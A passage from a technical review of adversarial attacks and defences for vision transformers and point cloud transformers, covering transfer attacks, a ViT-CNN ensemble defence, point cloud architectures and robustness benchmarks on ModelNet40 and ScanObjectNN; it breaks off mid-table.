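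The studies also used different perturbation budgets. Shao and colleagues observed that ViT perturbations could be even stronger than CNN perturbations when the budget was large, and they suggest that transferable perturbations need a larger budget. At 25 grey levels, however, some of the errors may come from the visible distortion itself rather than from features the networks share. The smaller budget on CIFAR-10 may be one reason transfer to the ordinary ResNets was so low there.

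### Weak features or weak attacks

Naseer and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples made on ViTs transferred poorly because of the models or because of the attack methods. They had noticed that larger ViTs were no better than smaller ones as source models. Under momentum PGD, perturbations made on DeiT-B fooled ViT-L on 57.5% of images, compared with 63.8% for those made on DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, even though DeiT-B has about 17 times as many parameters.

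Naseer and colleagues concluded that standard attacks use too little of the network. A ViT updates its class token in every block, but a standard attack uses only the prediction made from the final one. Applying the same classifier to the class token after earlier blocks turns one ViT into a set of classifiers of different depths. In the DeiT models, the later blocks classified many images correctly, but the first six had almost no accuracy. The team therefore added small modules, trained for one pass through ImageNet, so that the classifier could use the early blocks too, and then attacked all the depths together.

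The table gives the share of 5,000 ImageNet images on which perturbations computed on DeiT-B changed the target's prediction. The attack in the last row adds random resizing and padding to momentum PGD so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions.

| Attack on DeiT-B, 16/255 | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adapted | ViT-L, standard | ViT-L, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.6% | 45.7% | 30.5% | 41.7% |
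| PGD | 25.6% | 49.1% | 34.1% | 56.9% |
| PGD with momentum | 44.7% | 70.2% | 57.5% | 81.3% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 59.1% | 84.9% | 61.4% | 78.9% |

The adapted attack also made larger ViTs better sources. With momentum, the rate against ResNet-152 rose from 54.0% for DeiT-T to 61.7% for DeiT-S and 70.2% for DeiT-B. Perturbations computed on DeiT-B with momentum and random resizing also carried over to object detection, reducing DETR's detection score from 38.5 to 11.1, while the standard version reduced it to 19.9.

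This is strong evidence that the problem was largely in the attacks, but the added modules contain a convolutional block, so the source was no longer a plain ViT, and the convolution may have helped against CNNs. Attacking all depths without the modules raised the momentum attack's success rate against ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 54.3%, so about 10 of the 25 points gained do not depend on the modules.

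Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changed how the attack treats attention itself. An attention head multiplies its weights *A* by its values *V*, so a small change in the input affects the output in two ways:

$$d(AV)=A\,dV+(dA)\,V$$

Their attack keeps the first term and drops the second, so it treats the attention weights as constants. They argue that the weights are highly specific to the source network, so a perturbation that exploits them is less likely to work on other networks. With ViT-B/16 as the source, this change alone raised the average success rate from 27.0% to 42.5% against other ViTs and from 10.6% to 18.8% against ordinary CNNs. The effect is surprisingly large, because Lovisotto and colleagues later found that little gradient passes through the attention weights, although they checked only one photograph.

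The full method also perturbs a random subset of the patches at each step and favours larger changes within the budget. Wei and colleagues used four source ViTs and a budget of 16/255 to compare it with other attacks. The table shows their results, averaged over the targets.

| Attack | Eight ViTs | Four ordinary CNNs | Three robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 26.2% | 14.2% | 6.2% |
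| Averaging over shifted images | 20.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% |
| All depths, without added modules | 32.2% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Momentum | 49.1% | 35.6% | 21.5% |
| Full method of Wei and colleagues | 58.7% | 42.6% | 22.4% |

Averaging over shifted images was designed for CNNs, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears. It improved transfer to CNNs but reduced transfer to ViTs, so an attack's success depends on whether its assumptions hold for the target. Attacking the source ViTs at all depths barely helped against CNNs in these experiments, partly because some of those ViTs have few class tokens or none.

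Adding momentum alone to the basic attack achieves most of the improvement in transfer that the full method gets by adapting the attack to attention. Momentum was developed on CNNs and is not part of the full method, yet against robustly trained CNNs it comes within about a point of it. The adapted attack also still transfers less well across architectures, with a success rate 16 points higher against ViTs than against ordinary CNNs.

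*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) also adjusts the gradient, but by reducing its variance in each internal block as it passes back through the network. This probably makes the perturbation depend less on a few extreme values, which may be specific to the source model.

Mondal and Jagtap's 2026 review still relies on the early measurements, citing Mahmood and colleagues for the view that perturbations do not transfer easily between CNNs and ViTs in either direction. That view fits the standard attacks of 2021 better than the adapted ones. The review also describes a kind of perturbation, developed by Tan and colleagues, that works on both architectures but stays harmless until someone rescales the image, compresses it as a JPEG or changes its brightness curve.

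### Combining a ViT with a CNN

If few perturbations fool both architectures, a defender can use one network of each kind. Mahmood and colleagues tested this defence with ViT-L/16 and the largest BiT model for each data set, choosing between them at random for every input. They rejected the stricter rule of flagging any image on which the networks disagree, because it would also flag many clean images. Random choice gives a clean accuracy equal to the average of the two networks' accuracies, 85.4% on ImageNet.

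The defence looks useful against an attacker who targets only the ViT. On ImageNet, such an attack fooled ViT-L/16 every time but fooled BiT-152x4 on only 26.3% of images. If each network answers half the time, the expected success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63%, so robust accuracy appears to rise from 0% to 37%.

In one black-box test, the attacker could send up to 10,000 queries per image and saw only the predicted label. The ensemble improved robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice itself. An image near a decision boundary can receive different labels when the attacker sends it twice, which disrupts a search that depends on consistent answers.

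In a second test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data, labeled it by querying the ensemble, and trained a substitute ViT on those labels. Against perturbations computed on the substitute, the ensemble had 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. The difference between architectures probably helps more directly here, since a perturbation made on one substitute has to fool two dissimilar networks.

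The protection disappears when the attacker has both sets of weights. Mahmood and colleagues designed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) for this case. It takes the same kind of steps as PGD but combines the gradients of both networks. For one CNN and one ViT, the combined gradient is

$$G=\alpha_{\text{CNN}}\frac{\partial L_{\text{CNN}}}{\partial x}+\alpha_{\text{ViT}}\,\phi\odot\frac{\partial L_{\text{ViT}}}{\partial x}$$

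The factors α set the balance between the networks. The map φ emphasises the parts of the image that the ViT relies on most, which are estimated by multiplying its attention weights through all the layers. SAGA fooled the ensemble on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images. Perturbations that fool both networks are therefore common, but an attack on one network is not optimised to find them.

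The attack's success depends heavily on how the two models' gradients are weighted. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 47.5% robust accuracy when the weighting factors were equal, but 26% when they were tuned. The tuned factors were 0.998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for the BiT model, which suggests that the BiT model's gradients would otherwise have dominated. It is less clear how much the attention map adds, because the simpler joint attack used for comparison left out both the map and the tuning.

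The ensemble now looks less robust to black-box attacks than Mahmood and colleagues concluded. They regard it as highly robust to those attacks, though insecure against white-box ones. They attacked it with a substitute ViT and, less successfully, with substitute CNNs, but an attacker who guessed the design could train one of each and attack both together. The adapted attacks also weaken the assumption of low transfer between architectures. Naseer and colleagues' best attack on DeiT-B fooled a BiT version of ResNet-50 on 80.1% of images. If an attack fooled the ensemble's ViT every time and its CNN at that rate, it would succeed on about 90% of images, compared with 63% in the earlier calculation.

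## How point cloud transformers work and how point clouds are attacked

A point cloud is a set of points in space that represents an object or a room. Depth cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record point clouds, and researchers also make them by sampling the surfaces of computer-designed (CAD) models. Each point has three coordinates, so a cloud of 1,024 points, a common size in classification tests, contains 3,072 numbers.

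Image networks depend on a pixel grid, which a point cloud lacks. A 3×3 filter has a weight for the pixel above and another for the pixel to the left, but a point's neighbours can lie at any distance and in any direction. Reordering the points also leaves the object unchanged, so a classifier should give the same answer for every ordering. Some methods divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and apply 3D convolution to them. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of voxels grows with the cube of the resolution, and that rounding points to voxels may lose geometric detail. The networks below mostly take the points as they are.

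Three data sets recur in this research. ModelNet40 has 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. With that many test models, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point. ScanObjectNN has 15 classes of objects taken from scans of real indoor scenes. ShapeNet Part has 16,880 models in 16 categories and is used for a different task, labeling each point with the part it belongs to, such as the top or a leg of a table.

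### PointNet and DGCNN

PointNet processes each point separately and combines the results only at the end. *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which five layers, with the same weights for every point, turn each point's coordinates into 1,024 features. The network then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points (max pooling) and classifies the object from these maxima. Because the maxima don't depend on the order of the points, the output is the same whatever order the points are listed in.

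PointNet's output depends only on the points that supply the maximum value of at least one feature. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) calls these the critical points and uses them as starting positions for attacks. Moving any other point has no effect until one of its features exceeds the current maximum. This makes PointNet tolerant of missing points and random noise, but an attacker can target the critical points.

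DGCNN, the usual convolutional comparison, adds information about local shape. Its basic operation, EdgeConv, finds the 20 nearest neighbours of each point and computes

$$x_i'=\max_{j\in N(i)}\text{ReLU}\big(\theta_q\cdot(x_j-x_i)+\theta_p\cdot x_i\big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and the maximum is taken separately for each feature. The learned weights $\theta_q$ and $\theta_p$ are the same for every point and fixed after training, as in an image filter. The difference $x_j-x_i$ replaces the filter's fixed positions. In the first layer it is the direction and distance from a point to its neighbour.

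### Attention in Point Transformer

Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed weights with self-attention, which suits point clouds because it treats its input as a set. For a point with features $x_i$ and coordinates $p_i$, the Point Transformer layer computes

$$y_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\rho\big(\gamma(\varphi(x_i)-\psi(x_j)+\delta_{ij})\big)\odot\big(\alpha(x_j)+\delta_{ij}\big),\qquad \delta_{ij}=\theta(p_i-p_j)$$

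1. Find the 16 points nearest to point *i*.
2. Subtract each neighbour's coordinates from those of point *i*. A small learned network θ turns this offset into a vector $\delta_{ij}$, the relative position encoding.
3. Compute a query φ for point *i* and a key ψ for each neighbour, subtract the key from the query and add the position encoding. Another small network, γ, turns the result into a list of scores, one for each feature.
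4. Apply the softmax ρ to the neighbours' scores, separately for each feature.
5. Add the position encoding to each neighbour's value α, multiply by the weights feature by feature (⊙), and add up the results.

Point Transformer uses vector attention, which gives each neighbour a vector of weights, whereas a head in a ViT gives each token a single weight for all its features. Zhao and colleagues tested this design on S3DIS, a data set of scanned rooms. Replacing vector attention with ordinary attention lowered the network's segmentation score from 70.4 to 64.6 out of 100, and so did removing the position encoding. The score also fell when they used the position encoding only in the weights (67.0) or only in the values (68.7). The full network uses it in both, so moving a point changes both how much attention it receives and what it contributes.

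Between stages, the network reduces the number of points by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, until it has a quarter of the points. Each chosen point then takes the largest value of each feature among its 16 nearest neighbours in the set before sampling. Over five stages, the number of points falls from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16 and then 4, and the classifier uses the average of the remaining points' features. Attention is local in the early stages, but once only 16 points are left, attention over 16 neighbours covers the whole object.

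### Global attention in PCT

The Point Cloud Transformer (*PCT*; Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the same month. It uses the original transformer's dot-product attention, with every point attending to every other. The survey *3D Vision with Transformers* (2022) therefore classes PCT as global and Point Transformer as local.

When PCT classifies an object, it first samples the 1,024 points down to 512 and then 256, and each remaining point gathers features from its neighbours in a way modelled on EdgeConv. Four attention layers then process these 256 points instead of the raw points. Because the 256 points all attend to each other, PCT is close in structure to a ViT with its 197 tokens, and an attacker who controls one point that remains after sampling can influence all the others in a single layer.

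PCT also changes what each attention layer passes on. If $F_{\text{in}}$ holds the features entering the layer and $F_{\text{sa}}$ the output of self-attention, the layer computes

$$F_{\text{out}}=\text{LBR}(F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{sa}})+F_{\text{in}}$$

where LBR is a linear layer with normalisation and a ReLU. Guo and colleagues call this offset-attention, because it works with the difference between a point's features and the weighted average of the others. Using it in place of ordinary attention, with a modified normalisation of the weights, raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 91.0% to 92.0%. Gathering neighbours' features before attention raised it to 93.2%, so a good part of PCT's accuracy comes from a local step that resembles convolution.

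### Point Transformer V2 and V3

In the original Point Transformer, the network that produces the attention weights grows quickly as layers gain features, which leads to overfitting. In *Point Transformer V2*, Wu, Lao and colleagues (2022) therefore use one weight for each group of eight features, so a layer with 96 features needs 12 weights per neighbour instead of 96. They also multiply the difference between query and key by the offset between the two points, whereas the original only added the offset.

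Point Transformer V2 replaces farthest point sampling with grid pooling, which divides space into equal cells and merges the points in each cell into one. The merged point takes the average of their positions and the largest value of each feature. V2 still searches for each point's nearest neighbours before computing attention.

V3 drops that search. When Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Point Transformer V3*, timed V2, finding neighbours took 28% of the computing time and relative position encoding another 26%. V3 instead arranges the points in a line and lets each attend to others on the same stretch of it:

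1. Divide each coordinate by the cell size and round down, which assigns the point to a cell in a grid.
2. Give the cell a number according to its place on a space-filling curve, a path that visits every cell once and tends to keep nearby cells close together.
3. Sort the points by this number and cut the sorted list into patches of 1,024 points.
4. Compute ordinary dot-product attention within each patch.

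The simplest of these curves, the Z-order curve, numbers a cell by interleaving the binary digits of its three coordinates. If the first coordinate supplies the lowest digit, cells (2,0,0) and (3,0,0) are numbered 8 and 9, but the next cell, (4,0,0), is numbered 64. Neighbours can therefore end up far apart in the list. *Reducing the Gap Between Spatial and Space-Filling Curve Neighbors* (2026) describes such orderings as only partially preserving closeness. To compensate, V3 uses four orderings and shuffles them between attention layers. Two are based on the Z-order curve and two on the Hilbert curve, which is better at keeping neighbours together. V3 also replaces relative position encoding with a convolution over occupied cells before each attention layer, which makes it a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network.

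The benefit of larger patches outweighed the loss of precision. On ScanNet, another data set of indoor scans, V3's segmentation score rose from 75.0 with patches of 16 points to 77.3 with patches of 1,024. *PointNDF* (2026), a method for removing noise from point clouds, uses V3 with all four orderings to extract features. These applications involve larger clouds than a ModelNet40 object. With the standard patch size, an object of 1,024 points would fit into one patch, so V3's attention would be global, as in PCT.

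Another network, introduced in *Point Transformer* (Engel, Belagiannis and Dietmayer, 2020), has the same name as the original. Its SortNet module selects points by a learned score, and the network then relates the features around those points to features of the whole cloud. A reported result for "Point Transformer" may refer to either network, so readers need to check which paper the experiment cites.

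| Network | Which points exchange information in a layer | How the layer weights them |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | None until the final pooling | Not applicable |
| DGCNN | Each point and its 20 nearest neighbours | Fixed weights, then a maximum |
| Point Transformer | Each point and its 16 nearest neighbours | Attention, one weight per feature |
| Point Transformer V2 | Each point and its nearest neighbours | Attention, one weight per group of features |
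| Point Transformer V3 | Up to 1,024 points on one stretch of a curve | Dot-product attention |
| PCT | All points that remain after sampling | Dot-product attention |

### Shifting, adding and dropping points

Sun and colleagues define three attacks, which shift, add or drop points. The formulas use the same symbols as PGD on images, where *x* is the clean cloud, $U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$ is random noise within the budget and Π is clipping.

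The **shift** attack is PGD on the coordinates:

$$x_{s+1}=\Pi\big(x_s+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_{x_s}L(x_s,y))\big),\qquad x_0=x+U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$$

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the attack can change each coordinate by up to 0.05 and takes 200 steps of 0.005. That is enough to cross the allowed range several times, unlike the weak ten-step attacks in some image studies.

The **add** attack leaves the original points alone. It copies *N* of them, then shifts only the copies, *z*:

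$$z_{s+1}=\Pi\big(z_s+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_{z_s}L([x;z_s],y))\big),\qquad z_0=\text{sample}(x,N)+U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$$

The brackets mean that the network receives both sets of points. Sun and colleagues added 100 points to a cloud of 1,024. Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact clusters, shaped like balls or small aeroplanes, which a person might take for separate objects.

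The **drop** attack repeatedly removes the *k* points that seem most important to the correct answer:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s\setminus\text{top}_k\,\text{saliency}(x_s,y),\qquad \text{saliency}(x_i)=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance of point *i* from the centre of the cloud, which the attack defines as the median of each coordinate. Deleting a point is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. The score instead estimates how much the loss would rise if the point moved towards the centre, where it would no longer help to outline the surface. Sun and colleagues remove five points at a time, recomputing the scores after each round, until they have removed 100. Because the score is only a local estimate, the selected points may not be the best 100 to remove together.

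They treat shifting as the main threat because they found it the most powerful of the three attacks and consider the other two easier to detect. Xiang and colleagues excluded dropping so that the points would still cover the object's surface.

### Why budgets are hard to compare

Coordinates are continuous, so a point cloud has no equivalent of a grey level. Sun and colleagues scale each cloud to fit a cube running from −1 to 1 along every axis. They chose a budget of 0.05 because people can only just recognise the objects at that strength, and they compare it to the 8/255 commonly used for images. A budget of 0.05 is 2.5% of the cube's side length, equivalent to about 6.4 grey levels in an 8-bit image. If the cube's sides had length 1 instead of 2, the same budget would be twice as large relative to the object.

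An attacker also has fewer values to change in a point cloud. In the linear example used earlier for images, changing 150,528 values by 0.001 moved the score by about 1.5. With the same weights, changing 3,072 coordinates by 0.05 moves it by about the same amount. This rough comparison shows why a budget that would be large for an image may not be large for a point cloud.

Studies also limit different quantities. A limit of 0.05 on every coordinate lets a point move up to 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, along a diagonal. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) uses a step size of 0.05 when it limits the distance each point moves, but 1 when it limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole cloud, and 5 for attacks that aim at a specific wrong class. A whole-cloud limit of 1 allows all 1,024 points to move by about 0.03, or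 a single point to move by 1. Comparing 0.05 with 1 is therefore little help in judging which attack is stronger.

None of these limits works when the number of points changes, because they compare each point with its own original position. Xiang and colleagues use two alternatives for added points. Both find the nearest original point *x* in the clean cloud *S* for each point *y* in the attacked cloud *S′*. The Hausdorff distance keeps the largest squared gap, and the Chamfer measure takes the average:

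$$D_H=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2,\qquad D_C=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2$$

The Hausdorff distance and the Chamfer measure can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose one attack moves a single point 0.3 away from the surface and another moves all 1,024 points by 0.03, with each moved point still closest to its original position. The first attack has the larger Hausdorff distance (0.09 against 0.0009) but the smaller Chamfer measure (about 0.00009 against 0.0009). A method that minimises the Chamfer measure may therefore leave a few obvious outliers, while one that minimises the Hausdorff distance avoids them but may disturb the whole surface.

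Both formulas measure distance only from the attacked cloud to the clean one. Every point left after a drop attack coincides with an original point, so both distances are zero however many points the attacker removes. The only practical budget for a drop attack is therefore the number of points removed.

Even together, such limits don't measure whether an object keeps its shape. Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that moves points only along the object's surface. It fooled PointNet on 26.0% of the ModelNet40 objects that the network had classified correctly, compared with 90.1% for the same iterative attack without that restriction. The restricted attack leaves the surface looking almost unchanged but alters the density of points on it.

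### What happens when one point moves

A simplified layer with one feature and two neighbours shows how a small shift affects attention. Suppose points B, C and D are at distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 from point A. Each neighbour's score is −20 times its distance, and the values are 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D.

A's nearest neighbours are B and C. The softmax gives B a weight of 0.60 and C a weight of 0.40, so A's output is 0.60. Now an attacker with a budget of 0.05 moves B directly away from A:

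| Distance from A to B | A's neighbours | Their weights | A's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | B and C | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Just under 0.14 | B and C | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Just over 0.14 | C and D | 0.60 and 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.15 | C and D | 0.60 and 0.40 | −0.40 |

At first only the offset between A and B and the resulting attention weights change, so the output falls smoothly. Then D replaces B as a neighbour of A, and the output jumps by 0.80, four times as much as it had changed until then. The output of every other point that loses or gains B as a neighbour can change in the same way.

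The gradient at the starting position does not reflect this, because D has no effect on A's output until it enters the neighbourhood. The gradient accounts only for B and C, and extrapolating from it gives an output of about 0.36 when B reaches 0.15. After the switch, A's output no longer depends on B, so the gradient through A cannot be used to guide B back into the neighbourhood. An attack that follows gradients can therefore miss a damaging change of neighbours or lose one it has already found. DGCNN has the same problem because it also selects nearest neighbours.

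Farthest point sampling can spread the effect further. If two points are almost equally far from those already chosen, a tiny shift decides which one the network keeps. Each later choice depends on the earlier ones, so one change can alter much of the sample. In V2 and V3, a point that crosses the edge of a grid cell may join a different group or move to a distant place in the ordering. The ordinary gradient contains no information about these regroupings, because rounding a coordinate down has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. V3's random shuffling of its orderings also makes an attack harder if it stays on, because repeated passes over the same cloud may then give different gradients.

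The direct evidence for such problems comes from adversarial training, where Sun and colleagues found that farthest point sampling made PCT unstable to train, because each attack step changed the cloud and therefore which points the network sampled. We can reasonably infer that the same instability causes gradient masking in a trained network, but their experiment did not isolate that effect.

They solved the training problem by removing the sampling and applying two EdgeConv layers to every point before attention. Their PCT therefore differs from Guo and colleagues' in two ways that matter for robustness. Attention runs among all 1,024 points instead of 256, and its input features come from the same convolution that DGCNN uses.

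## Direct attacks on point cloud transformers

Most of the evidence on how a point cloud transformer withstands white-box attacks comes from a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which compared PointNet, DGCNN and PCT. DGCNN was clearly the most robust. PCT usually came second, but whether it was more robust than PointNet depended on the data set and the training.

### Shifted points

The main test used ModelNet40 and the 200-step shift attack described earlier, with a budget of 0.05. Adversarial training used seven larger steps.

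| Network | Clean accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, default adversarial training | Robust accuracy, tuned adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.0% | 0.0% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| DGCNN | 91.3% | 2.9% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| PCT | 91.9% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

With standard training, none of the networks is usefully robust, and DGCNN's 2.9% is only about 70 of the 2,468 test objects. Adversarial training produces clear differences in robustness between the networks and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, by at most 2.4 points for the tuned versions.

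The tuning changed the learning-rate schedule for all three networks. It also removed PointNet's T-Nets, small modules that transform the whole cloud at once, and, as described earlier, replaced PCT's point sampling with EdgeConv, which makes the tuned PCT a hybrid of graph convolution and attention. The switch to EdgeConv does not explain why PCT trails DGCNN, because the default version trailed by 14.5 points and the hybrid trails by 12.9. EdgeConv may not have helped PCT much either, since DGCNN gained 3.3 points from the new schedule alone and PCT gained 4.9 from the schedule and EdgeConv together.

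The ranking on ModelNet40 is also stable across training runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated the tuned training with five random seeds, average robust accuracy was 37.9% for PointNet, 61.7% for DGCNN and 48.9% for PCT. DGCNN also stayed ahead under PGD with momentum, PGD with a different loss, and APGD, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. None of these attacks was gradient-free, and a gradient-free attack would have been the best test for gradient masking.

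Other budgets show when PCT falls behind. All the networks below trained with a budget of 0.05.

| Data set | Budget | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 0.02 | 63.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| ModelNet40 | 0.04 | 46.2% | 70.9% | 61.3% |
| ModelNet40 | 0.05 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| ModelNet40 | 0.06 | 25.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| ScanObjectNN | 0.02 | 43.6% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| ScanObjectNN | 0.04 | 28.5% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
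| ScanObjectNN | 0.05 | 23.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| ScanObjectNN | 0.06 | 17.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |

At a budget of 0.02, PCT is within about two points of DGCNN on both data sets. The gap is much wider at 0.05.

On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans, PCT is less accurate than PointNet at a budget of 0.05 but more accurate at the other three. Its accuracy falls by 14.6 points between 0.04 and 0.05 but only 1.4 points between 0.05 and 0.06, while the other networks decline more evenly. The low accuracy at 0.05 was consistent with further training, as five runs averaged 20.6%. However, the uneven decline suggests that the results for different budgets may come from different networks or attack settings, so they are weak evidence that PCT is the least robust network on real scans.

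### Added and dropped points

Sun and colleagues also let the attacker add or drop 100 points. In each case, the adversarially trained networks had trained on the same kind of attack.

| Data set | Attack | Training | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Add | Standard | 78.6% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| ModelNet40 | Add | Adversarial | 83.3% | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| ModelNet40 | Drop | Standard | 66.6% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
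| ModelNet40 | Drop | Adversarial | 88.6% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| ScanObjectNN | Add | Standard | 57.6% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| ScanObjectNN | Add | Adversarial | 59.4% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| ScanObjectNN | Drop | Standard | 48.5% | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| ScanObjectNN | Drop | Adversarial | 64.2% | 77.1% | 73.7% |

With standard training, PointNet is the hardest network to fool by adding points and the easiest to fool by dropping them. PCT loses almost 40 percentage points of accuracy on ModelNet40 when the attacker adds points, four times as much as PointNet. Adversarial training reduces the gap between the best and worst networks in that test from 26 percentage points to three.

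When the attacker drops points, PCT always falls between the other two networks, closer to DGCNN. Some adversarially trained networks are more accurate under this attack than on complete clouds. PCT, for example, correctly classifies 85.9% of complete ModelNet40 objects and 91.2% of attacked ones. Sun and colleagues explain that these networks were trained only on reduced clouds and so fit them better.

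### Self-supervised pre-training

In self-supervised pre-training, a network first learns a task whose labels come from the data itself. Sun and colleagues tried three such tasks before adversarial training:

- *Rotation*: the network predicts how far an object has been turned.
- *Autoencoding*: the network compresses the cloud into a short vector, and a second network rebuilds the cloud from it.
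- *Jigsaw*: the procedure cuts the space around an object into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffles them, and the network predicts which cube each point came from.

The table shows the best robust accuracy on ModelNet40 for each task at a budget of 0.05. The last column gives the results of combining the outputs of three networks, one for each task.

| Network | No pre-training | Rotation | Autoencoding | Jigsaw | Three combined |
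|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| DGCNN | 62.0% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| PCT | 49.1% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

Pre-training removes PCT's 11-point lead over PointNet. Each figure is the best of several versions, which slightly exaggerates the gains, but five new runs of the best setting gave similar averages of 51.8% for PointNet, 66.9% for DGCNN and 51.0% for PCT. PointNet gained the least on ScanObjectNN, where the best setting raised it from 23.7% to 25.5%, compared with 30.9% to 41.3% for DGCNN and 20.5% to 28.7% for PCT.

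PCT gained most from combining networks. Sun and colleagues found that perturbations made on a network with one kind of pre-training often failed on networks with the other kinds, so an attack on the combination has to work against all three networks at once. But the combined PCT uses three times the computation and is still less robust than a single DGCNN without pre-training.

When PCT learned a rotation or jigsaw task alongside classification, instead of before it, its robust accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 49.1% to between 40.9% and 44.3%. PointNet still improved, and DGCNN stayed about the same. Rotating or shuffling an object gives its points very different coordinates. Sun and colleagues suggest that these unfamiliar inputs interfere with learning to classify, especially in a network where every point affects every other. Autoencoding, which leaves the input unchanged, did not cause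 a similar drop in PCT.

### Does attention spread the damage?

Sun and colleagues attribute the ranking to how each network combines information from different points. EdgeConv combines a point only with its neighbours, so the resulting features describe the surface around it. Once a network has learned to make these features robust, they can keep small shifts from affecting the answer. PCT's attention lets every point influence every other, so a few shifted points can disturb the features of the whole object. PointNet learns no features of the local surface, so it lacks this protection against shifted points.

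The results for added points on ModelNet40 partly fit this account. With standard training, robustness falls from PointNet to DGCNN to PCT, as each point influences more of the others. In PointNet, a perturbation that alters the output of the T-Nets transforms every point at once. Removing the T-Nets raised average robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%, which may also support this account, although the results varied considerably between runs.

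PointNet's overall result is harder to explain this way. Its points exchange no information before the final pooling, so a perturbation can't spread between them, yet after adversarial training it is the least robust network on ModelNet40. Limiting the spread is therefore not enough, and the explanation also depends on its second claim, that good local features correct errors. But without adversarial training, local features did not protect DGCNN. It failed almost completely when points were shifted and did much worse than PointNet when points were added.

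More recent tests suggest that locality alone does not guarantee robustness, even after adversarial training. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) tested five non-transformer networks on ModelNet40, including PointNet++, which applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods in several stages. It also proposed MAPR, a training method that gives the network measurements of local curvature and point density and penalises changes in its prediction when the object is slightly rotated or jittered. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and under a second attack that averages the gradients of several networks.

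| Network | Training | PGD | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Adversarial | 21.6% | 7.5% |
| PointNet++ | Adversarial | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| DGCNN | Adversarial | 42.6% | 50.9% |
| PointNet++ | MAPR | 61.8% | 47.5% |
| DGCNN | MAPR | 50.2% | 47.2% |

The second attack did more damage than PGD to PointNet and PointNet++, so PGD missed many effective perturbations on these networks. Judged by the lower figure for each network, adversarially trained PointNet++ is only slightly more robust than PointNet and more than 30 points behind DGCNN, although both PointNet++ and DGCNN learn local features. With MAPR, PointNet++ and DGCNN are almost equal. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, partly because Alonso and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of perturbations in training but limited the change to each coordinate in the attacks. The figures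 do show that the benefit of learning local features depends heavily on the training.

The jigsaw results are also mixed evidence for Sun and colleagues' argument that jigsaw works best because it teaches local features. Jigsaw improved DGCNN more than the other tasks did. But PointNet gained 10 to 12 points from rotation and autoencoding, which they describe as more global, and only two more from jigsaw. For PCT, the choice of task made almost no difference.

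The hybrid PCT makes the comparison with DGCNN more informative because both networks start with local features from EdgeConv. The main difference is that PCT then applies four attention layers where DGCNN applies more EdgeConv. This makes attention a plausible cause of the gap, but the networks also differ in width, training settings and the number of neighbours EdgeConv uses (32 in PCT and 20 in DGCNN). DGCNN is also not strictly local, because its later layers choose neighbours by feature similarity, so two neighbours may lie far apart on the object. A PCT whose attention covered only nearby points would test the explanation directly, but Sun and colleagues did not include one.

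### The pooling step

The choice of final pooling alone can change robust accuracy by more than the gap between PCT and DGCNN. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained PointNet with different ways of pooling its point features, then attacked each version with 200 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 0.05.

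| Pooling in PointNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
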